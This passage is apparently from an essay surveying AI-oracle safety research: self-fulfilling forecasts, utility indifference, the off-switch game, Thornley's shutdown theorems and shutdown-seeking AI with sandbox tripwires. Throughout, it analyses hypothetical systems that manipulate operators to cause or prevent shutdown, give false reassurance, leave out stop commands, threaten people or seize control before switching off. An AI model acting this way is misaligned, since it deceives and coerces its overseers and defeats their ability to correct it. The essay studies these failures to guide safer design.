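Even when everything works, the operator reads "6" and the company earns 7.8. This matters a great deal for forecasts of share prices, elections or the success of a business plan, but not for next month's rainfall, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that the answer assumes nobody will learn it, which is false for everyone who reads it. Armstrong accepted a version of this limitation in the contest announcement in exchange for safety.

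The obvious alternative is to ask for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when the public reacts to it. But there may be several correct forecasts. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. A forecast of 10% would be correct because it would scare them off, and a forecast of 90% would also be correct because it would attract enough money. The oracle's choice between these forecasts therefore determines her startup's chance of success.

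Scoring the oracle on what happens after people read its forecast can also make it dishonest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes the forecast with the highest expected score from the one that matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is published.

An invented example shows how a false forecast can score better than an honest one. A bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast, and announcing a forecast adds half the announced probability to that chance. Announcing 20% is honest, since the chance becomes 10% + 10%, and the expected squared error is 0.16. Announcing 0% is false, because the bank still has a 10% chance of failing, but the expected squared error is only 0.10. The oracle scores better by giving false reassurance because an unlikely failure is easier to predict. A counterfactual oracle would say 10%, and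 announcing that would raise the chance to 15%.

The 2023 paper develops scoring rules for yes-or-no forecasts that are meant to reward honesty in such cases. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed collection of records, without random erasures. Nothing caused by the predictor's answers would feed back into its training. A separate program that people can inspect would select what to release. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, this program would choose among them by explicit, auditable criteria.

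Bengio and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects. These arguments give reasons to expect small numbers, but they are not measurements of a working system. The result doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse a correct answer.

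*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes removing the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts by having the oracle report a set of values. The oracle would give the smallest set that stays correct whichever part of it people believe. In simple cases, this is the range from what would happen without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value people would reach if they kept asking for updates. For the company, that range would be 6 to 10.5.

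The startup case is less simple. In the paper's worked example, the chance of success is 40% without a forecast, and repeated updates lower it towards 10%. The smallest set therefore includes 10% but leaves out 90%, although a forecast of 90% would also have come true. A more neutral version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and reports a range from 10% to 90%, which is correct but gives the founder very little information. The designers would have to choose between the two versions, but could do so before anyone asked a question.

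## How does a kill button change what the system has reason to do?

When a mechanism ends each run at a fixed point, nothing the oracle prints can change how long it runs. With a kill button, the operator chooses when to end the run, based partly on what the oracle has printed so far. The oracle can therefore make the operator more or less likely to press the button, and whether it has a reason to do so depends on how much reward it gets for being shut down.

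Suppose an oracle writes a long answer in two parts and earns a reward of 10 for finishing it. The operator reads the first part and then presses the button with a probability of 0.5. The oracle can lower that probability to 0.1 by putting some effort into reassuring the operator, or raise it to 0.9 by putting the same effort into alarming him. Doing either takes effort away from the answer, so finishing it then earns only 9. The table shows the oracle's expected reward in each case.

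| Reward for being shut down | Oracle leaves the operator alone | Oracle reassures him | Oracle alarms him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Finishing is worth 10 to the oracle. If shutdown is worth nothing, the oracle does best by reassuring the operator, even though this makes its answer worse. If shutdown is worth 12, it does best by frightening him into pressing the button. If shutdown is also worth 10, it does best by leaving him alone.

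*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that this pattern is general. A system will take an action that gives up some reward to make a press less likely if the reward for shutdown is low enough, or to make a press more likely if it is high enough. In the example, the oracle leaves the operator alone as long as shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If influencing him meant giving up only 0.1, that range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03. So the more easily an oracle can persuade people, the more precisely its designers have to set the reward for shutdown.

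### What a good button would require

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They list five requirements for a system with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other systems, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
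5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

Thorstad leaves out the ban on causing a button press, since it may be good if a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe encourages people to stop it. The ban makes more sense for an oracle, which can cause a press only by printing something, true or false, that worries the operator.

A simpler idea is to penalise the system for deceiving the operator or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the system would still gain by misleading the operator in some way that the designers' definition of deception had missed. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it burning bread. They want a system that has no reason to look for such tricks.

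### Paying the system for what it loses

A fixed reward of 10 for shutdown works only while finishing is also worth 10. If the first part goes well and finishing becomes worth 15, the oracle would lose 5 by being shut down, so it again has a reason to reassure the operator. Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the shutdown reward as the expected value of finishing changes.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system takes a first action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. *U*_*N* is its normal reward, and *U*_*S* is a reward for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the system receives *U*_*N*. If somebody does, it receives *U*_*S* + *f*(*a*), where

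*f*(*a*) = 𝔼[*U*_*N* | no press, *a*] − 𝔼[*U*_*S* | press, *a*].

The first term gives the system what it could have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. If the oracle's first part gives it an expected 10 for finishing, and shutting down properly gives it 1, then *f*(*a*) is 9 and the oracle expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed.

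The compensation depends only on the first action, so it doesn't affect what the system does after a press. The system can then gain only by shutting down properly. Before a press, it won't give up anything to change the probability that the button is pressed, because its expected total is the same either way.

Soares and colleagues also prove that the system chooses its first action exactly as if it believed nobody would ever press the button. An oracle with this reward would not slant the start of its answer to reassure the operator. But it would also have no reason to put its main finding first in case he stopped it halfway.

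### No reason to look after the button

The delivery driver who gets paid for his lost afternoon no longer has a reason to leave his phone off, but he has no reason to charge it either. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as one aim of this line of research. The formula that Soares and colleagues tested does not achieve this aim.

Their example is a system that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. Suppose that, if nobody presses the button, software with a stop command is worth 10 to the system and software without one is worth 10.01 because it takes less work to write. If someone does press it, the version with the command earns a shutdown reward of 1, while the other earns −1,000 because the machinery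 keeps running.

For the version with the command, the compensation is 10 − 1 = 9, which brings the total after a press to 10. For the version without it, the compensation is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, which brings the total to 10.01. The system leaves the command out to gain 0.01, however badly the designers rate the result, because the compensation cancels the whole penalty.

This failure seems less serious for an oracle in a box than for a robot, because the oracle has few opportunities to damage its own button. It becomes serious when the oracle's answer is a program or the design of a machine, because the oracle would have no reason to include a working off switch.

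According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure but makes the system act as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

### Pressing the button to avoid bad news

The formula can also make a system arrange its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system receives a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the system only watches, its expected reward is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average normal reward without a press is 10. The compensation after a press matches that average, so the system's expected reward is now 10 whichever way the coin lands.

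An oracle can't press its own kill button, but it can frighten the operator into pressing it. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of being answerable, which would give the oracle a reward of 10, and otherwise the oracle gets nothing. If the oracle prints something alarming whenever the honest answer is "I don't know", and the operator reliably presses the button, only the successful runs end without a press. The compensation then gives the oracle 10 for the failures as well.

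Soares and colleagues thought it might be possible to fix this flaw by changing how the system reasons about what would have happened if no one had pressed the button. They were less hopeful about making it maintain its shutdown mechanism, because the refund that causes the neglect is central to the method. They used the button as a simple model for studying correction in general and did not expect anyone to use these formulas in real machines.

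### A system that wants a second opinion

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to give the system a positive reason to let people switch it off. Their system aims to do whatever is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the system was about to do something she would regret.

Suppose an oracle has drafted some advice that is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

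- It can act at once by releasing the advice before he can stop it, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer by announcing what it intends to release and waiting. If he is a perfect judge of his own interests, he lets good advice through and stops bad advice, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The oracle does best by deferring. It gains 4 compared with acting at once, which is the expected harm that the operator prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain is small when the system is nearly certain that the action is good. An oracle that is 99% confident expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from deferring.

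Real operators make mistakes. If he makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, he lets good advice through with probability 1 − *q* and bad advice with probability *q*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.4 × *q* × 10 = 6 − 10*q*,

which is more than 2 only while *q* is below 0.4. For the oracle that is 99% confident, the limit is 0.01. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal in size, as they are here, the oracle defers only if it thinks the operator is less likely to be wrong than it is.

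This can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also work out a more realistic case in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the system's belief about the action's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from deferring is

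Δ = *σ*² · 𝔼[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| · P(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action of value *U* go ahead, *π*′ is the slope of that curve, and *C* is the event that she overrules the system's best guess. The first term grows with the system's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the system would lose if she pressed the switch at random. With the toddler, the second term is larger, because the car is fairly certain what to do and the child's decisions barely track what is good for him or her.

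Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also assume that the human's decision is the system's only source of information about what she wants. If the system could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out and decide for itself.

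This argument applies only to an oracle whose goal is to benefit the operator. An oracle rewarded for accurate rainfall forecasts learns nothing about the rain when an operator reaches for the button. To that oracle, a press is effectively a random event, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system never gains by letting a random event decide whether it keeps running. One attraction of oracles was that their makers would not have to give them the goal of benefiting the operator.

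### When the operator's signal is unreliable

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a game in which chance picks the value of the action and only the human knows it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the system can count on learning that value from the human.

In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her reply always reflects what she wants. If her reply is misleading with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so Rob does better by booking without asking when *ε* is above about 1.2%.

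Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Mishearing can be fixed, but people do misreport their preferences, and an AI that couldn't consider this possibility would be bad at many tasks. Reducing the error rate doesn't restore the guarantee either, because for any rate above zero, Neth can construct an assistant confident enough in its own judgement not to ask.

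Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to gathering free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that deferring differs from gathering information because Rob also gives up the option of ignoring Alice's reply. If her error rate is 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but he will book the hotel whatever she replies.

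Rob also may not have reason to listen. Good's result assumes a system that maximises expected reward and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. A designer might prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a system can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it. A realistic system also could not be certain of always applying the standard rule exactly, because doing so takes too much computation.

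The system may also lose some reward by deferring to the operator, as it does in one version of the game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In the earlier example, a loss above 4 would be enough to stop the oracle from waiting for the operator. For the oracle that is 99% confident, a loss above 0.1 would be enough.

One reply to Neth is that a system *should* sometimes overrule a person who is likely to be mistaken, as with the toddler. Neth agrees that this is reasonable if the system starts with sensible beliefs about what people want. But the reason for making the system uncertain was that nobody knows how to write down human preferences correctly, and writing down the correct starting beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. This objection seems to me to concern what the theorem guarantees rather than how often a system would defer in practice, so a long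 run of good behaviour would not refute it.

 Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough to make failures a practical concern.

Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection. If programmers told a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The system is uncertain about the details of its goal but not about the mistaken rule it uses to learn them, so it has no reason to treat an objection to the rule as a correction.

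### Three theorems about useful systems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how much the difficulty depends on the system strictly maximising expected reward, and proves three theorems from weaker assumptions about its preferences.

The First Theorem concerns a system that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

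- The system's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It does not care how probability is divided between prospects that it ranks equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
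- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Such a system will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. An oracle that prefers finishing its answer to stopping halfway will therefore reassure the operator whenever doing so has no downside for it.

Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores how a request to stop can change what the system prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. A system that cares about respecting people's wishes would take this into account. It would also care whether it had interfered with the button after such a request, and that concern breaks one of Thornley's conditions.

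Thorstad's reply works for an oracle that places some value on the operator's wishes, but an oracle that values only accurate forecasts has no reason to heed a request. Thornley doubts that training could reliably make such an oracle averse to interfering with the button. Designers could penalise every form of interference they thought of, but the oracle might learn to avoid only those forms and still use misleading arguments, promises or threats that they had not penalised. It might also learn an aversion too weak to hold when an opportunity to interfere was unusually attractive. Thorstad answers that designers need to train in this specific aversion only if the oracle is already inclined to ignore people's wishes when a catastrophe is at stake.

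The Second Theorem explains why a useful system will usually have some preference about the button. It again assumes that preferences don't depend on what else is available and that they are consistent across three or more prospects. It adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the system either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. If it regards them as equal, even the slightest improvement to one makes the system prefer that one.

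Thornley's example is a system that discovers facts, which is close to an oracle. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either case. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 pairs. The system can value both runs equally in at most six of them, because each short run can match only one long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other and so has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

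In the Third Theorem, Thornley proves that a system will sometimes act to prevent or cause a later press of the button, even when this means achieving less of its goal early on. The theorem keeps the conditions of the Second Theorem and adds two assumptions. The system cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down, and it is patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Thornley also proves that a more patient system will sacrifice more.

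Suppose the fact-finding system would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between stopping after the first step and running for a second step in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second than find 50 facts in the first and shut down, so it would give up those 50 facts to keep the button from being pressed.

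Even a myopic oracle may have to read for the first hour of its run before it can write anything worthwhile. If it is patient enough to do that, it may also be patient enough to spend part of that hour making sure nobody interrupts the next one. Thornley considers the option of training systems to be less patient, but making a system any less patient within a run also makes it less useful.

### No preference between a short run and a long one

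Thornley proposes giving up completeness and building a system that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an oracle would prefer a good ten-minute answer to a bad one, and a good one-hour answer to a bad one. It would have no preference between any ten-minute answer and any one-hour answer.

Thornley's proposal differs from utility indifference because the system doesn't rank runs of different lengths against each other. If a system regards two prospects as exactly equal, adding one fact to the longer run makes it prefer that run. Under Thornley's proposal, adding a hundred facts would make no difference. The Second and Third Theorems no longer apply, since both require complete preferences. The First Theorem still holds, but the system never has a preference for a longer or shorter run that would give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Designers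 also don't need to calculate a compensating reward that changes with the system's prospects.

Thorstad examines a version that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in small grid games. They score a system's neutrality between run lengths by

−Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*. The score is highest when every available length is equally likely. They score usefulness separately, by comparing what the system achieves with the most it could have achieved in a run of the same length.

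Thorstad mainly objects that a neutral oracle performs worse. Suppose an oracle can choose between a quick answer worth 1 and a thorough one worth 100. A neutral oracle tosses a coin and averages 50.5, while an ordinary one always gives the thorough answer. The neutral oracle still counts as perfectly useful, because each answer is the best possible in the time it takes. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he has kept his money. The man ignores how his choice affects whether he goes to jail, just as the oracle ignores how its choice affects the time it has to work.

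The objection is weaker for an oracle than for a robot that must decide for itself how long to work. An operator who wants a thorough answer can set the time limit, and the oracle only has to do its best within it. Only the button could then end the run early.

That arrangement reveals a problem with the neutrality score, though. If the operator would press the button in 1% of runs, the score is about 0.08. It reaches its maximum of 1 when he presses it in half of them. A system that pursued a high score for its own sake would have a reason to provoke him into pressing the button more often. Training would need to leave the system with no preference about length, rather than a preference for making the lengths equally common.

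Thornley's proposal also gives the oracle no reason to repair a broken button. His definition of the shutdown problem does not require repair, whereas Soares and colleagues count a tendency to repair safety measures, or at least to report the damage, as part of corrigibility. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite approach, in which the system wants to be shut down, and has to answer the objection that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button.

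## What if being shut down is what the system wants?

In the sum *R* + (1 − *p*)*V*, a system avoids shutdown because *V*, the reward it expects from staying on, is positive. If *V* were negative, the system would gain by making shutdown more likely. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this for an idealised agent in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and suggested that designers could use it as a safety device.

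### Why the sign of the reward matters

At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. If nothing arrives, the agent counts as dead, because it has nothing to respond to and never acts again. The agent's model of the world gives a probability to everything it might receive next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues treat the shortfall as the probability of death. If the model gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, the probability of death at that step is 0.1.

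A dead agent collects no reward, so death is worth exactly zero to it. Whether zero is good or bad depends on what else is on offer. Suppose the agent has ten steps left and can earn 0.9 at each:

- Staying on earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 and dying earns 0, so the agent stays on.
- If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on earns 10 × (−0.1) = −1 and dying still earns 0, so the agent dies.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, because it makes every option equally worse. Death is an exception because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. The theorems cover an agent that knows how its environment works and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. The agent never takes that action if its rewards are positive, and always does if they are negative.

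An agent that learns about its environment never sees evidence of its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking an action is equally likely to be one that kills it half the time or one that never does. If it survives three attempts, it should think there is only a one in nine chance that the action is deadly. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving a risk always makes such an agent more confident that it is safe. By the same reasoning, if an agent wanted to die and its off switch worked only half the time, surviving a few attempts could make it doubt the switch and look for another way to die.

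Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next. On that reading, the theorems are weaker evidence of how an agent regards its own end. The dispute matters little for a system whose designers represent shutdown explicitly and choose a reward for it.

Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards to build a tripwire, a device that shuts a system down once it shows a dangerous ability or does something dangerous. Somebody has to specify what sets off an ordinary tripwire, and a very capable system may find a way around it. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, without anyone having to specify or enforce a condition. They called the proposal tentative because such an agent would itself be dangerous, and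 it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

### Making the system earn its shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson develop the idea of a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. If the system could reach its off switch, it would press it at once and do nothing useful. The designers therefore block its access to the switch until it has completed a task.

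The designers choose an obstacle that a dangerous ability would overcome. If they are worried about hacking, they put the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock. A system that can hack will open the safe and turn itself off, while one that can't has to do what people ask. If they are worried about the system getting onto the internet, they publish the shutdown procedure on a website. If they are worried about a robot escaping from a locked room, they put the switch just outside the door.

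Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as the system using less than a set amount of computing power, and reward the system in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They also claim that the same goal would suit a system that manages a business and one that writes software, since only the task that earns the shutdown would differ. Finally, they expect the goal of shutdown to be easier to train than utility indifference, which needs an exact balance between rewards.

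Another benefit is that the system stops acting once it succeeds. A system whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips might make a million and still be only 99.999% sure that it had succeeded, so it would have a reason to keep making and counting them. A system whose goal is to be shut down can't do anything more to make sure once it is off. It is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it can tell that it isn't off.

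The third benefit is that the goal of shutting down acts as a tripwire, which the system itself tries to set off. If it develops a dangerous ability, it uses that ability to shut down, even if nobody is watching. Conitzer points out that people who set ordinary tripwires may not know what to look for, especially if the system is trying to avoid detection.

One worry is that the system would work harder than others to acquire dangerous abilities, because those abilities would help it reach its off switch. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such abilities help with almost any goal, and that designers should make completing its task the easiest way for the system to get shut down. In the forum draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI*, they also considered giving the system the goal of either not developing dangerous abilities or shutting down. A system without those abilities would already meet this goal,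 though they noted that writing a reward for it would be a challenge.

### A protein question with an off switch

*Self-shutdown AI*, a forum post based on a contest entry, applies the idea to a question an oracle might answer. The operators want a program that works out which chain of amino acids would fold into a given three-dimensional protein shape. They put a very capable system in a box without internet access. If its goal is to solve the problem and it escapes, it has reason to take over more computers, collect laboratory equipment and stop anyone from interfering.

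The post proposes giving the system the goal of being shut down as soon as possible. A checking program tests the system's solutions using AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acids. If a solution is good enough, the program shuts the system down. The operators also tell the system about other ways to be shut down, including a list of people willing to do it, an internet address that triggers shutdown with a single request, and a big red button.

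When the system shuts down, the operators find out why. If it submitted a valid program, they have their answer. If it got onto the internet and sent the request, they have found a flaw in its containment and can fix it before trying again. An escaped system would have no use for the world's computers because one request would give it everything it wanted.

The system's goal is to pass the check, and its work on proteins is only a means to that goal. A program that fools the checker would achieve the goal just as well as one that works, so the design depends heavily on the checker being hard to fool.

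The post lists other ways the design could fail. The system might gather resources first because they make any goal easier to achieve, or it might ignore its instructions once it was free. It might also build a second AI to advise it on how to shut down, and new systems raise their own problems. The post also jokes that the chief scientist shuts the system down after a bloody pentagram appears on his dining-room wall. Critics of shutdown-seeking AI are seriously concerned that a system could scare people into shutting it down by more ordinary means.

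### A weak box inside a strong one

In Conitzer's version, the system's primary goal is to be shut down, and it tries to be helpful only if it can't achieve that. It runs inside two nested software sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any ability that would worry the designers could break out of it. A simple, fast and reliable off switch is just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The system can also exchange text with people through a restricted interface.

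The designers build a way out of the inner sandbox for each ability they fear. For unrestricted internet access, they set up a public web page that opens the sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. For manipulation, they supply puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these puzzles must be easier than manipulating the operators. The web page might cover manipulation too, since a system that could manipulate people could presumably get one of them to visit it. The inner sandbox is too strong if the system can manipulate its operator but can't get out.

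The wording of the goal matters. If the goal is to press the button, the system might find a way to press it without shutting down, and keep pressing it to be sure. If the goal is to be off by any means, the system might choose a destructive one. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

### A theorem and its four assumptions

Conitzer asks what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. He describes each system by a list of scores, one for each ability, and calls one list lower than another if every score in it is lower. For every dangerous list *c*, he assumes that there is a lower list *a* such that:

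- (a) any system that scores at least *a* can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) before building a system with scores *c*, people build one with scores *b*, somewhere between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it;
- (c) that system immediately breaks out and presses the button;
- (d) people then immediately stop building stronger systems.

It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous system. Suppose somebody built one with scores *c*. By (b), people had already tested a weaker system with scores *b*. By (a), that weaker system could break out, and by (c), it did and shut itself down. By (d), people stopped there, so they never built the system with scores *c*.

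The proof is sound, but as Conitzer says, it rests on very strong assumptions. Suppose a system is dangerous if it scores at least 8 out of 10 for hacking or persuasion, and can open the inner sandbox if it scores at least 5 for hacking. A system with 3 for hacking and 9 for persuasion is dangerous but can't get out, so assumption (a) fails. Adding a persuasion puzzle that opens the sandbox at a score of 5 would fix that, but a system whose only dangerous ability was one nobody had thought of would still be unable to get out.

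Assumption (b) fails if progress comes in large jumps. If one system scores 4 for persuasion and the next scores 9, people never test a system in the range that would have given them a warning. Designers could widen that range by opening the sandbox at a score of 2, but then more of the harmless systems would shut themselves down instead of working.

Assumption (c) requires the system to have the intended goal and to act on it without delay. Conitzer gives the example of a system that has already learned to always complete every objective. It might put off shutting down until it had done as well as possible on its secondary objective, perhaps by making major changes in the world. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of seven current models always stopped when told to, even when they could verify the order. However, nobody had made shutdown the goal of these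 models.

Assumption (d) is about people. A company whose system keeps shutting itself down could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system until it does its job, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. Competitors might push each other to take larger risks.

Conitzer also considers a weaker claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safeguards never reduces safety. Even this can't hold in general, because a powerful system that stayed on by accident might turn out to be good for us. To make it hold, he would have to assume that people want every uncomfortably capable system off. More practically, wanting to be shut down could give a system a new reason to do harm.

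### Threatening people into pressing the button

Suppose an oracle assigns a value of 1 to being shut down and 0 to staying on. If it works on the question, it has a 0.8 chance of producing an answer that earns its shutdown. If it threatens the operators with something dreadful, it has a 0.95 chance of being switched off, so it makes the threat.

Commenters on the forum draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI* thought this problem would be worst for the most valuable tasks, because a task like automating AI safety research is extremely hard, and failing so catastrophically that people shut the system down is much easier. One commenter also saw no reason for the system to stop at threats, since doing real harm would make people more likely to shut it down, as long as it could do more harm if left running.

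In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that manipulation would not significantly harm anyone, because it would only get the system shut down, and people could start again with another. This misses the objection, which is that the system would do harm first in order to get shut down. The published version of *Shutdown-seeking AI* grants that a manipulative system could be unsafe or useless, and treats this as a problem of designing the system's environment. If a system that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself turned off, the designers adjust the next version so that this is less rewarding than doing the task.

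The operators could make the threat less rewarding with a "slow shutdown", reducing the system's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. If the oracle values this at 0.5, the threat is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the oracle does better by working on the question. But the operators would then have to leave the system slightly on just after it had threatened them. The worse the threat, the harder it would be for them to resist cutting the power completely, and the oracle could anticipate that.

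A footnote in the draft suggests having two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown, which the system wants, and one for a "sad" shutdown, which it wants to avoid. The operators could then switch off a threatening system completely without rewarding it. This seems a better deterrent, but it also gives the system a reason to stop anyone from pressing the sad button, which is the problem shutdown-seeking was supposed to remove.

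Another commenter doubted that the risk was unique to shutdown-seeking systems, since a system with any goal that depends on what people do might threaten them. The commenter argued that people should commit to shutting the system down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose its work but learn how to build a better system.

The critic replied by comparing two AIs. One threatens to blow up a building unless people shut it down, and the other threatens to do so unless they give it $100 for a staples factory. People will try to switch off the AI that wants staples, and it can't make any once it is off, so it has something to lose by making the threat. The AI that wants to be shut down gets what it wants whether people give in or defend themselves. People also have more reason to give in to it, because shutting it down stops the harm directly, whereas the other AI might take the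 money and carry on.

Complying immediately still looks like the best policy for an operator facing a credible threat, because the system then has no need to carry it out. But this policy makes threats the easiest way for the system to achieve its goal. An oracle can make a threat just by writing a line of text, so operators who gave in to every threat would get very few answers. A box limits what an oracle can credibly threaten to do, and operators can ignore empty threats, but only if they can tell which ones are empty.

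Goldstein and Robinson describe the loss of useful work as a "safety tax". If it is too high, some companies will build more dangerous systems instead. They suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then deploying systems with other goals. This avoids the loss but also removes the tripwire from the systems the public uses. Thorstad argues that whether a safety tax is justified depends on how much systems resist shutdown, and why.

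### Harm on the way to the button

A system that never threatens anyone could still do damage while ensuring its shutdown. Conitzer worries that it might delay and make major changes in the world to make certain that its plan and any backup plans would work. A commenter on the draft suggested that a system wanting to stay off for good might first disempower humanity permanently, so that nobody could revive it.

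Goldstein and Robinson reply that simply attempting shutdown is more reliable than taking control first, because people would resist a takeover and might block the system from achieving its goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody revives the system later if it presses its button now, and a 10% chance that people stop it and keep it running if it tries to take control first. Then it does better by pressing the button. But the reply works less well for more capable systems. If people had only a 0.1% chance of stopping the system, taking control first would be the better choice.

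They add that people who notice a takeover attempt can let the system shut down. That would limit the damage, but it would also leave the system with little to lose by trying.

Designers could instead give the system the goal of being off for a while. It would then have no reason to resist being revived, but it might set up defences before it shut down, so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. This is more likely if it also has some other goal to return to.

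Conitzer would include speed and minimal side effects in the goal, though researchers are still working out how to specify a minimal effect on the world. He also describes a stranger possibility, in which a system reasons that other AIs in its position will probably decide as it does. Under some theories of rational choice, it should then go out and help them shut down before pressing its own button, because its helping them is evidence that they would help it. Requiring the system to shut down without help from other AIs might prevent this, but the example shows how carefully designers would have to word the goal.

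### Time spent looking for a way out

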